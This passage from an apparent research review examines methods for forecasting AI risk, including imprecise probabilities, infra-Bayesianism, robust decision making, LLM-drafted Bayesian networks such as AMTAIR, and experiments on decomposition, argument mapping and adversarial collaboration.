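A credal set can also preserve what experts agree on when their probabilities differ. Suppose two experts agree that a war and a breakthrough in chip design are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their forecasts gives 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both happening, whereas independence would require 1/4. The average therefore implies a connection between war and chips that neither expert believes in, while a set containing both experts' distributions does not.

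### When evidence widens the range

Learning something can widen a forecaster's range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability between 20% and 80% to the claim that an AI company has already automated all its coding in secret. An insider paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true answer ("yes" or "no") on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. Before the toss, the forecaster's probability of heads is exactly 50%.

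The coin lands with "yes" showing. It has landed heads only if "yes" is the true answer, so the probability of heads now equals the probability of the claim, which is 20% to 80%. The range would be the same if "no" were showing. The forecaster therefore knew in advance that seeing the coin would replace an exact probability of heads with this range.

Defenders of credal sets point out that each member of the imaginary committee has reasoned correctly. The members always disagreed about the claim, and the toss has made their probabilities for the coin depend on their views of the claim. The defence is fair, but dilation still undermines a useful result from ordinary probability theory, that free information never makes decisions worse on average.

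A forecaster who starts with the widest possible range of probabilities, 0 to 1, can't narrow it with ordinary evidence, because for every possible final probability, some starting value in the range leads to it. To learn from the evidence, the forecaster has to exclude some extreme views at the start, and the evidence may not show which.

### Acting on a range

Suppose a government would lose 100 units if A and B both came true, and can buy a safeguard that prevents the whole loss. If the probability of both is between 0.12 and 0.56, the expected loss is between 12 and 56 units. Every probability in that range makes the safeguard worth buying for 10 units and not worth buying for 60. At 30 units, it is worth buying if the probability is above 0.3 but not if it is below.

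Elga thinks that no satisfactory rule can settle such cases. The argument uses two bets on some claim, offered one straight after the other to a person whose probability for it is 10% to 80%:

- The first bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- The second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. The first bet is attractive only if the probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. The range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so a permissive rule lets the person refuse each bet in turn. A rule that always uses the midpoint, 45%, avoids this, but then the person could have just given 45% instead of a range.

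Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that the argument fails against one rule, which is to choose the action whose worst expected result across the range of probabilities is best. Someone who follows this rule can see that taking the first bet will lead them to take the second, for a certain $5, and that refusing the first will lead them to refuse the second too. They therefore take both. But following the rule sometimes means paying to avoid learning something relevant.

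Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. But Bradley, who defends imprecise probability, drew "largely negative" conclusions from applying it to climate policy. A July 2026 post, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, uses Elga's view to reject an argument that impartial altruists have no grounds for preferring one action to another.

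### Leaving some belief uncommitted

Dempster–Shafer theory lets a forecaster assign some weight to "don't know". For claim A, the forecaster might assign 0.4 to "true", 0.2 to "false" and 0.4 to "don't know". The belief in A is then 0.4, the weight that directly supports it, and the plausibility of A is 0.8, all the weight that doesn't count against it. These two figures work much like lower and upper probabilities.

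The theory also has a rule for combining independent sources of evidence, which discards the conflicts between them and rescales the rest. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this can go badly wrong. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that transformative AI will arrive before 2030, another is 99% sure that it will arrive after 2040, and both give the remaining 1% to the 2030s. Under the rule, it is certain to arrive in the 2030s, because that is the only period neither expert ruled out. To get a sensible result, the experts have to allow for being wrong. If each leaves 10 percentage points from their favoured period uncommitted, the 2030s get only about 1%.

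Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from these ideas, adds a base rate and uses it to divide up the uncommitted belief. With the same figures for A and a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. In the standard version, this opinion is equivalent to having seen two cases in favour and one against. That makes the opinion easy to update, much like the imaginary samples that Jackson and colleagues use for expert estimates, but the forecaster must decide how many cases an argument about AI is worth.

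### Preparing for the worst case

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an AI agent could learn and act in a world too complicated for it to model. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. Proofs that such an agent will learn usually assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. That assumption is unrealistic, partly because the world contains the agent itself, along with other agents just as complicated.

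A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second digit in a long string is zero, with no restriction on the others. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. If the hypothesis is correct, the agent will do at least that well on average, whatever the other digits are.

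This is the worst-case principle that Elga discussed, with a different method of updating. The agent keeps track of what was at stake in events that didn't happen, so the policy it chose at the start remains the best by its own standard. It never has to pay to avoid information, because it could always have chosen a policy of ignoring the information. The theory is less helpful to human forecasters, who would still have to decide which distributions to include. If they include every conceivable disaster, all policies have equally bad worst cases.

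The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took an interest in imprecise probability through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme set out to develop mathematical proofs that an AI system's actions would keep risk below a chosen limit, according to a model of the world. If the model contains a set of distributions, the modeller doesn't need to invent an exact figure for every unknown, but the proof has to hold for every distribution in the set. A set wide enough to reflect the modeller's uncertainty may include some distributions under which the risk exceeds the limit, and then no proof is possible.

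### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates likelihood on a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" (0% to 1%) to "virtually certain" (99% to 100%). It also rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. On these scales, someone could rate both heads on a well-tested coin and an AI catastrophe "about as likely as not", but with very high confidence for the coin and very low confidence for the catastrophe.

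Readers can understand a statement such as "likely, with low confidence" without any mathematics, but they can't calculate with it. Two independent claims that each have a probability of 70% have a 49% chance of both being true, but no rule gives the confidence in that result if confidence was medium in one claim and low in the other. It is also unclear whether the statement means that the probability is above 66% but might change, or that it might already be much lower.

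The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a role similar to that of the IPCC's assessments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described the evidence and the experts' disagreements in prose, without a formal scale like the IPCC's. Confidence ratings could have helped readers separate risks with many documented cases, such as AI-assisted fraud, from risks that rest mainly on argument, such as an AI takeover.

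### Plans that work in many futures

titotal's advice about AI timelines was to choose plans that work under many possible futures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, have developed a method for this called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where experts don't know or can't agree on the right model or the probabilities to put into it. Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate it in thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. Water managers have used the method to plan for shortages in the Colorado River basin.

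The table gives invented losses for three government plans, depending on when AI automates AI research.

| Plan | By 2028 | By 2035 | Not before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose strict limits now | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Prepare limits and impose them if AI research speeds up | 35 | 20 | 10 |

One common test is regret, the difference between a plan's loss in a given future and the smallest loss any plan could have achieved in it. The largest regret is 50 for strict limits, 80 for doing nothing and 15 for preparing limits. Preparing limits is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it is never far from the best, so a government can choose it without agreeing on a date.

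The method still relies partly on judgments of probability. Somebody who gave the three futures probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80% would expect to lose 11 units by doing nothing and 12.75 by preparing limits, so the robust plan would be slightly worse for them. Analysts also have to decide which futures to include in the table. If they added one in which the limits themselves caused a disaster, doing nothing might be the best choice. Leaving that future out amounts to treating it as too unlikely to matter.

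### The case for a single number

Single probabilities are much easier to score than ranges. A forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 1" is never wrong, so a score for ranges has to reward narrow ones without encouraging people to overstate their certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians have proved that no single-number score can reward honest reporting of imprecise probabilities the way the Brier score does for exact ones. This is a serious drawback of ranges in a field where forecasters have made large errors and need to learn from them.

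A range may be no less arbitrary than a single probability. Someone who can't justify 0.6 for claim A will find it just as hard to explain why the range should stop at 0.4 and 0.8. They could make the endpoints vague too, but then they would have to justify how vague to make them. Defenders of credal sets reply that every model of belief simplifies, and that a range simplifies less than a single number does.

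People have to act, however they express their uncertainty. A government that pays 30 units for the safeguard is acting as if the probability of A and B is at least 0.30, and one that refuses is acting as if it is at most 0.30. Under the worst-case rule, a government would pay up to 56 units for the safeguard, as if the probability were 0.56, but would use a probability of 0.12 when considering an investment that paid off only if A and B both happened. Stating a single probability makes such differences visible and lets others ask whether the government has a reason for them.

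But the purchase shows only that the government treated the probability as above 0.30. It might have bought the safeguard with a probability of 0.35 or 0.90, or with no exact figure in mind. The philosopher Mark Kaplan similarly argued that saying 0.8 under pressure to name a number doesn't give anyone a reason to believe 0.8 rather than 0.7. A forecaster can meet both demands by publishing one probability for scoring and a range beside it. Readers can then check whether their own decision would change anywhere within the range.

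## Can language models turn arguments into formal models?

Building a formal model by hand takes so long that few people do it. Meyer estimates in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that MTAIR's team needed 200 to 400 hours of expert work for each argument it formalised. A language model can read a long paper in minutes. In May 2025, Meyer completed AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), a system in which a language model also drafts the Bayesian network.

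### From prose to a network

Suppose a forecaster writes: "If computing power keeps growing, a leading AI company will probably have automated all its coding by the end of 2030. With enough computing power, AI could be setting the company's research directions within two years of that." AMTAIR would process this as follows:

1. A program strips out the formatting and selects the passages that contain an argument.
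2. A language model lists the claims and what causes what, in the text notation Argdown. Here it should find growth in computing power (K), automated coding (A) and AI-set research directions (B), with arrows from K to A, from K to B and from A to B.
3. A program turns each missing probability into a question, such as "What is the probability of B if A is true and K is false?"
4. The language model answers the questions and adds the numbers to the Argdown text. Meyer calls the resulting notation BayesDown.
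5. A program builds the network and draws a diagram in which users can click on a claim to see its probabilities.

People can correct the structure after the second step, before the language model adds any numbers.

Here is the small network from earlier in BayesDown. The last two probabilities for B, which the earlier calculation didn't need, are also invented.

```
[B]: AI sets research directions within two years of full automation. {
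  "instantiations": ["b_TRUE", "b_FALSE"],
  "priors": {"p(b_TRUE)": "0.438", "p(b_FALSE)": "0.562"},
  "posteriors": {
    "p(b_TRUE|a_TRUE,k_TRUE)": "0.6",
    "p(b_TRUE|a_TRUE,k_FALSE)": "0.2",
    "p(b_TRUE|a_FALSE,k_TRUE)": "0.5",
    "p(b_TRUE|a_FALSE,k_FALSE)": "0.1"
  }
}
  + [A]: A leading company's coding is fully automated by the end of 2030. {
    "instantiations": ["a_TRUE", "a_FALSE"],
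    "priors": {"p(a_TRUE)": "0.58", "p(a_FALSE)": "0.42"},
    "posteriors": {
      "p(a_TRUE|k_TRUE)": "0.7",
      "p(a_TRUE|k_FALSE)": "0.3"
    }
  }
    + [K]: Computing power keeps growing at its recent rate until 2030. {
      "instantiations": ["k_TRUE", "k_FALSE"],
      "priors": {"p(k_TRUE)": "0.7", "p(k_FALSE)": "0.3"}
    }
  + [K]
```

The outcome comes first, with its causes indented below it. K appears twice because it affects both A and B. "Instantiations" are the possible states of a claim, "priors" are its overall probabilities, and "posteriors" are its conditional probabilities. Statisticians normally use "posterior" for a probability updated on evidence. The overall probabilities of A and B follow from the other numbers, so anyone can recalculate them to check the file for mistakes.

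Meyer's plus signs mark causes, so some of the reasons for A on the earlier map don't belong in the network. For example, engineers' reports that AI speeds up their work are evidence for A, but they don't cause it. The language model also has to remove any feedback loops, which a Bayesian network can't contain.

### Tests and errors

To find out how much careful readers agree, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic, Johannes and Jelena Meyer, to independently turn the same paper into a network. The paper, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, is about how near-term AI could add to existential risk, for instance by compromising political decisions. Each reader took four to six hours. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to Meyer's thesis, reports that they agreed on about 85% of the main causal links and 70% of the claims. Their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6, and some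 differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

The appendix reports that AMTAIR achieved an F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 on the structure of well-organised arguments. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that were extracted. At that level, a network with 29 arrows might have about six wrong arrows and be missing about six others. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. AMTAIR's probabilities were within 15 percentage points of the experts' estimates 70% of the time.

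These figures are weak evidence because Meyer doesn't say how many texts they cover. The thesis's main chapter on the system, *AMTAIR*, leaves comprehensive validation to future work and describes what tests "would likely reveal". The chapter says AMTAIR processed the Bucknall paper in under two minutes, but the appendix on that paper, *Bucknall Case Study*, only predicts how well the system would perform.

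An error of 15 percentage points can also matter a great deal. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities were 15 points lower, their product would fall from 5.1% to 0.8%. If each were 15 points higher, capped at 100%, the product would rise to 18%.

Meyer's *Prompt Engineering* reports that in early versions, the language model invented claims to complete an argument and confused causes with logical support. Meyer reduced these errors by instructing the model to reveal the structure already in the text and by showing it examples. The model still tends to miss links that an author implies but doesn't state. For example, if an author writes that current methods might align AI but that companies' incentives make technical solutions insufficient, the system may extract two unrelated claims.

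Some differences between models of the same text aren't errors, because the text can reasonably be read in more than one way. Meyer gives the example of a passage saying that advanced AI will probably seek resources and try to preserve itself, which could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One reader might draw a single chain from advanced AI to unaligned goals to catastrophe. Another might list alignment failure as a separate cause. Only the second model has a variable that someone could change to see how much improving alignment would help.

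Meyer's largest test was Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which became a network of 23 claims and 29 arrows. The published extract contains a serious mistake. It gives the permanent disempowerment of humanity a probability of 20.8%, and existential catastrophe a probability of 95% if humanity is disempowered and zero otherwise. Those figures imply about a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the extract lists 5%, which is Carlsmith's own total. The 20.8% is the product of Carlsmith's first three probabilities, so the language model seems to have used the running total for premise 3 instead of the one for premise 5, which is 5.4%.

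A toy example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass has a similar fault. The conditional probabilities imply that the sprinkler is on about 32% of the time and the grass is wet about 45% of the time, but the file has the two figures swapped.

People make such mistakes too. Meyer's own summary of Carlsmith's argument lists the probabilities in a different order and replaces one of the 40% figures with 50%. The summary's probabilities multiply to 6.4%, but it gives the result as 5%.

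### Numbers the author never gave

The forecaster's two sentences about computing power contain no numbers, but the network needs seven probabilities. "Probably" is a guide to the chance of A if K is true, and "could" is a very weak guide to the chance of B if A and K are both true. The text gives no indication of the other five, including the chance that computing power keeps growing, so the language model has to supply them.

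AMTAIR does this on a large scale. Its Carlsmith network required answers to more than 100 questions, while Carlsmith's argument has six probabilities. For example, the network gives developers a 90% chance of deploying a system if incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive, and a 30% chance if incentives are weak and the AI isn't deceptive. These are reasonable guesses, but they aren't among Carlsmith's six. Meyer tells the language model to reveal the author's own view when it extracts the structure, but to "estimate" when it adds the probabilities. BayesDown doesn't label whether the author stated a number or the language model translated it from words or made it up.

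The difference matters when someone uses the network to judge a policy, such as Meyer's example of a rule requiring companies to certify an AI system as safe before deploying it. Meyer lowers the chance that a company deploys a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and finds that the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to 1.2%. Meyer attributes the 70% to Carlsmith's model, but none of its six premises gives that probability. If the starting figure were 30% and certification cut it to 15%, the risk would only halve.

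When neither the text nor the language model provides a value, Meyer assumes as little as possible, which for a yes-or-no claim means a probability of 50%. That is a strong assumption about an unlikely event, although Meyer calls it conservative.

Running the extraction several times can help find ambiguous passages, because the networks will probably differ there. This is less useful for checking probabilities, since a language model may produce the same made-up number each time. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than the versions of GPT-4 and Claude that Meyer used and would probably make fewer reading mistakes, but they still can't recover a number that the author never had in mind.

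### Asking the model for its own estimates

*Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) describes a tool that takes a request for an estimate in ordinary language and uses a language model to write the program, so the user doesn't need to know Squiggle. The language model chooses the variables and ranges, and the tool doesn't try to represent an author's view. If it wrote the earlier program about task lengths, the model would have to decide whether each doubling takes "3 to 7" months or "2 to 12". Both ranges look equally authoritative in the code, so a user should ask where each range came from before relying on the answer.

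SaferAI uses language models as substitute experts because few people know both AI and a particular risk well. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* presents nine of the group's models of AI-enabled cyber attacks. If each needed 800 numbers, as in the earlier example, one expert would have to supply 7,200 for all nine. The human experts first make estimates alone, then discuss and revise them. Murray and colleagues simulate this process with language models, and say that before using the results, they compared them with human experts' estimates.

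Such a comparison can show that a language model is a good stand-in for experts on a given risk model, but not that either is right, because there is still little data on harm from AI-enabled attacks. Simulated experts may also gain less from discussion, because people bring different experience to it, whereas copies of one language model contain much the same information.

Murray and colleagues also used a language model for the easier job of ranking benchmark tasks by difficulty. The model ranked the tasks in three ways, by scoring each one separately, by repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. The combined ranking closely matched the order given by experts. This is encouraging, but ranking tasks correctly doesn't require knowing how likely a criminal group is to succeed with an AI that can do them.

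The argumentative language models that Gorur and colleagues tested produce reasons as well as numbers, so people can challenge a particular reason. In the earlier map for A, a reader who rejects the argument about chips can delete it, which raises A's strength from 0.6 to 0.8. The base scores are still the language model's estimates, so the fixed rule makes the calculation transparent but doesn't make the inputs more reliable.

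### Checking the numbers against each other

A consistency check tests whether a forecaster's answers obey the rules of probability. It doesn't require waiting for the outcome, so it is particularly useful for distant events. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 58% to A, 54% to B if A is true, and 40% to A and B together. The first two answers imply that the third should be 31%, so at least one of the three is wrong.

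Meyer found that language models often break these rules when they estimate probabilities one at a time. Checking for such violations would also have caught the error in the Carlsmith extract, because 95% of 20.8% isn't 5%.

A Bayesian network can hide inconsistencies in a language model's probabilities, because it calculates the overall probabilities from the conditional ones. Its results are always consistent with each other, even if the language model would have given different answers to direct questions. A modeller should therefore ask the language model for some of the overall probabilities separately and compare them with the network's results.

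Passing the check is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster who treats every claim as an independent coin toss is perfectly consistent. A failed check doesn't show which answer to change, and the model that Yuan and colleagues trained to make such corrections gained little without the reasoning behind the forecasts.

### Can AI forecasters supply conditional probabilities?

Most of the numbers an AI system would have to supply for a Bayesian network are conditional probabilities. AI forecasters now match superforecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The systems seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions.

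The forecasting experts interviewed by Astral Codex Ten expected AI to improve gradually at conditional forecasts, with no sudden jump once it learned how to make them. In autumn 2026 they thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute was working on a benchmark that would measure this better within a few months.

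They also described a failure that matters for forecasts of transformative AI. An AI forecaster told to assume very fast AI progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow. In the K-A-B network, fast growth in computing power should raise the chance of A, but its effect on other claims might be small or even negative. If the assumption pushes every estimate up, the network will show strong connections that the forecaster has no basis for.

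### From conditional to causal forecasts

Even an accurate conditional probability may not help someone who has to make a decision. Suppose a government wants to know how likely A would be if it stopped the growth in computing power. If growth stops without government action, a likely reason is that investors have lost interest in AI, which would make A less likely in other ways too. The figures below are invented.

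| Case | Probability | Chance that growth stops by itself | Chance of A if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors lose interest | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Investors stay interested | 70% | 20% | 40% |

If growth stops by itself, the chance that investors have lost interest rises from 30% to 60%, and A has a probability of 22%. If the government stops growth for unrelated reasons, the chance that investors have lost interest stays at 30%, and A has a probability of 31%. The government needs the second figure. A forecaster who answers the ordinary conditional question correctly will give the first, which makes the policy look more effective at preventing A than it is.

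The institute's experts suggested building causal forecasts from many conditional ones, much as in this table. An AI would estimate the outcome under every combination of background conditions, then weight each estimate by how likely that combination was before the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human forecaster but take an AI only some extra computing. At least one company does something similar, but no studies have measured how well it works.

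The method depends on a kind of conditional question that AI has had difficulty answering. Random errors would partly cancel out over the 1,024 answers, but an error common to all of them would remain. Somebody also has to choose the right conditions. If the list leaves out investors' interest, the AI will make the same mistake as before. If the list includes something the policy would change, such as later spending on AI, the forecast will miss part of the policy's effect.

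*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, instead restricts the problem to decisions that meet four conditions: one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision is coming soon, and it will be hard to reverse. Full context helps because a forecaster who knows everything the decision-maker knows learns nothing more about the world from the choice. These conditions might hold for a grantmaker but are much less realistic for a law that hundreds of politicians have to pass.

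Nobody can rerun history to check a causal forecast, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The forecaster receives a written report on a game at turn 60, without seeing later turns. The researchers can load the saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times. For example, they might give one civilisation a new technology and find that it goes to war in 45 of 100 games, compared with 30 of 100 without the change. The estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. With 1,000 games with the change and 1,000 without, the margin would shrink to about 4.

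The researchers can also look at games in which the civilisation developed the technology by itself. That civilisation may have been richer to begin with, so wars may be more or less common in those games for reasons other than the technology. Comparing the two sets of games shows how much the correct conditional forecast differs from the correct causal one, and whether an AI can tell them apart. Failure in Freeciv would be a clear warning that an AI may also fail on questions about AI policy, but success wouldn't guarantee success on those questions, because Freeciv has fixed rules that an AI can learn.

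In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) have already used simulated Freeciv worlds for a different test. They asked language models to forecast quantities whose growth accelerates but might suddenly break off, as often happens in finance and epidemics. The more capable models gave worse probability distributions. A forecaster who recognises the growth and confidently extends it can do very badly if it breaks off. The AI Futures Project's models share both features, since AI speeds up its own development and a government or a chip shortage could interrupt it. So anyone using a language model to fill in such a forecast can't assume the most capable one will give the best probabilities.

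## Does making the structure explicit improve judgement?

Language models have made it easy to draft a formal model, but doing so is worthwhile only if people judge better with the formal model than without it. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1970s. Most used problems whose answers the researchers already knew, which makes the results easy to score but hard to apply to AI.

### Splitting up an estimate

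MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied decomposition, in which people estimate a quantity by estimating its components and multiplying them. In two published studies that they reanalysed, decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems where the true value was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six others. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates across ten problems. As they had predicted, decomposition again helped when the values were extreme and uncertain.

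A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the answer is the product of three quantities, and someone's guess at each is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. Decomposition is then a great improvement if a direct guess would have been wrong by a factor of 100, but it makes the estimate worse if a direct guess would have been within a factor of 1.5.

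Some AI forecasts involve quantities like this. Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed to train something like a human brain could have been wrong by many orders of magnitude, so breaking it into parts was probably sensible. The result is less relevant to Carlsmith's chain, which multiplies probabilities. His errors may also have a common cause. Someone who trusts people too much to keep AI under control will set several of the six probabilities too low, and errors in the same direction don't cancel. If all six were a third too low, their product would be less than a tenth of the correct value.

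### Missing branches and unpacked events

A fault tree can mislead people by leaving things out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people trees of reasons why a car might fail to start. The trees had four to eight branches and were drawn in different ways. People hardly noticed when branches were missing.

Suppose a full tree attributes 30% of failures to the battery, 20% to the fuel system, 20% to the ignition, 20% to the starter and 10% to all other causes. If someone deletes the ignition and the starter, "all other causes" should rise to 50%. A person who doesn't account for the omission will leave it much closer to 10% and spread the rest over the remaining branches.

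Nobody has a complete tree for AI catastrophe, so the "other" branch matters more there than it does for cars. Barrett and Baum included a catch-all branch for unlisted ways of building a seed AI, but readers who assigned probabilities to their diagram would probably give that branch too little weight. Carlsmith allowed from one or two percentage points to about five for scenarios that his premises miss.

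The other relevant result in *Fault Trees* is that people judged a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is then

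P(H) = support for H / (support for H + support for A).

Breaking a description into its parts, or "unpacking" it, usually increases its support, because people think of evidence they would otherwise have missed. The experiments confirmed that people judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when the alternative is unpacked.

Suppose that, for some person, an AI catastrophe has a support of 1 and its absence has a support of 4, which gives a catastrophe a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. (All the support figures here are invented.) If a questionnaire lists accidents, deliberate misuse and AI takeover separately, and their supports add up to 1.8, the probability rises to 31%, although the person has learned nothing new. If the questionnaire instead lists several ways for things to go well, and this raises the support for no catastrophe from 4 to 7.2, the probability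 falls to 12%. If it lists both the kinds of catastrophe and the ways for things to go well, the probability returns to 20%.

A list of steps required for an outcome is also a list of ways it could fail to happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps therefore list ways for transformative AGI not to arrive, while Soares's list of things that must go right for humanity lists ways for disaster to happen. If support theory applies here, the first list should make people's estimates of the probability of transformative AGI too low, and the second should make their estimates of the probability of disaster too high. This would explain part of the multiple-stage fallacy, and also the opposite error in disjunctive arguments. This is an extrapolation, because support theory is about lists of alternatives, not sequences of steps.

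A modeller can reduce the effect by describing both outcomes in equal detail. Checking that the two probabilities add up to 1 won't help, because Tversky and Koehler found that they usually do. The inconsistency appears when people judge three or more possibilities separately and the probabilities add up to more than 1. It is smaller when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, but forecasters have no set of past AI catastrophes to count.

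Unpacking can still improve a forecast. Someone who had forgotten about misuse should raise their estimate when reminded of it, and forecasters who gave low probabilities to recent AI achievements might have done better with a longer list of ways those achievements could happen.

### Teams that build Bayesian networks

CREATE, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, funded four academic teams to develop software for structured group reasoning. IARPA planned an independent test of all four systems, but so many unpaid volunteers dropped out that it ended the test without useful data. One team had expected this and ran its own trial with paid participants.

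That team's system is BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi). In the Delphi method, people work on a problem separately and anonymously, then see each other's answers and revise their own. BARD uses this method at every stage of building a Bayesian network, from choosing the variables to writing a report on the result.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 198 people to teams using BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks they worked on three probability problems. One involved a pattern called "explaining away". For example, wet grass makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, but learning that it rained should return the probability that the sprinkler was on to where it started. People find this adjustment difficult. Another problem required combining two pieces of evidence that may share the same error, which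 people also find hard.

Markers gave points for correct answers and for the observations that justified them. The effect size in the table is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. CREATE's final target was 1.0 on a similar measure.

| Problem | Individuals' share of points | BARD teams' share | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 27% | 57% | 1.6 |
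| Kernel Error | 20% | 54% | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | 14% | 27% | 1.4 |

These effects are very large, even though Korb and colleagues had taught the individuals pen-and-paper methods that were enough to solve every problem exactly. They also disguised some reports from each group as reports from the other, and found no sign that the format influenced the markers.

But the trial compared teams using networks with individuals using ordinary documents, and it didn't test teams using ordinary documents. BARD's report template also included reminders to make the kind of points that earned marks. During training, 29% of those assigned to BARD dropped out, compared with 12% of the others, so the people who remained in the BARD teams may have been more determined.

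Two earlier experiments help separate the causes. People working alone with BARD outperformed people working alone with Microsoft Word (effect size 0.8). In an experiment led by Fergus Bolger on the Delphi part, people drew their own network structures, then saw other people's and revised their own. The revisions brought improvements of 0.5 to 1.3. Network-building and feedback therefore both seem to help, at least on problems of this kind.

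This is hard to apply to AI, mainly because the problems gave people all the probabilities they needed. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which prevents arithmetic mistakes if people enter the right numbers. Someone modelling AI risk has to choose the variables and invent most of the numbers.

Correct arithmetic can still matter. In the contest entry on misaligned AGI, allowing for shared causes roughly tripled the estimated risk, and few people could make that correction in their heads. But the very large gap between Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's estimates comes almost entirely from their inputs, and BARD's success is no evidence that building a network would settle which inputs are right.

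### Learning to map arguments

The best-known study of argument mapping, *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), tested what undergraduates learned from a 12-week seminar in which they used software to diagram arguments from contemporary philosophy papers. One of the researchers was Adam Elga, the philosopher who argued against imprecise probabilities.

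The students answered logical reasoning questions from the entrance test for US law schools before and after the seminar. Their scores improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group's. Their final essays also scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than those of students in a parallel lecture course, and the markers didn't know which course an essay came from. The researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, so some of these differences may come from the kind of student who chose it.

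Other studies found similar results. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) found that diagramming significantly improved first-year students' writing, even after allowing for several other explanations. Korb and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz, in which a one-semester course using argument maps improved critical thinking by about 0.6 standard deviations at best, compared with other courses.

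Law school questions have right answers, and a philosophy paper already contains the argument that a student has to find. These skills would help someone read Carlsmith's report and see which premise an objection attacks, but they would help less in deciding how likely the premise is. The gains also came from months of practice making maps, so a reader who glances at somebody else's map of the AI debate can't expect the same benefit.

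### Two camps and 250 possible cruxes

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe this century. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tested whether structured discussion could explain why people disagree, and perhaps bring their views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the test, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

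The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who in its 2022 tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The other 11 participants were researchers concerned about AI risk. For eight weeks in 2023, the two camps read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

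Over the course of the debate, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the growing response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. The debate itself therefore changed forecasts even less than the medians suggest.

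Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, because each camp could summarise the other's best arguments well. The choice of participants may be part of it, since the sceptics had already kept their low forecasts through a tournament that rewarded people for persuading each other. Adversarial collaborations don't always change minds in other fields either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that simply talked, so their results can't show whether looking for cruxes worked better or worse than ordinary conversation.

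### How informative is a question?

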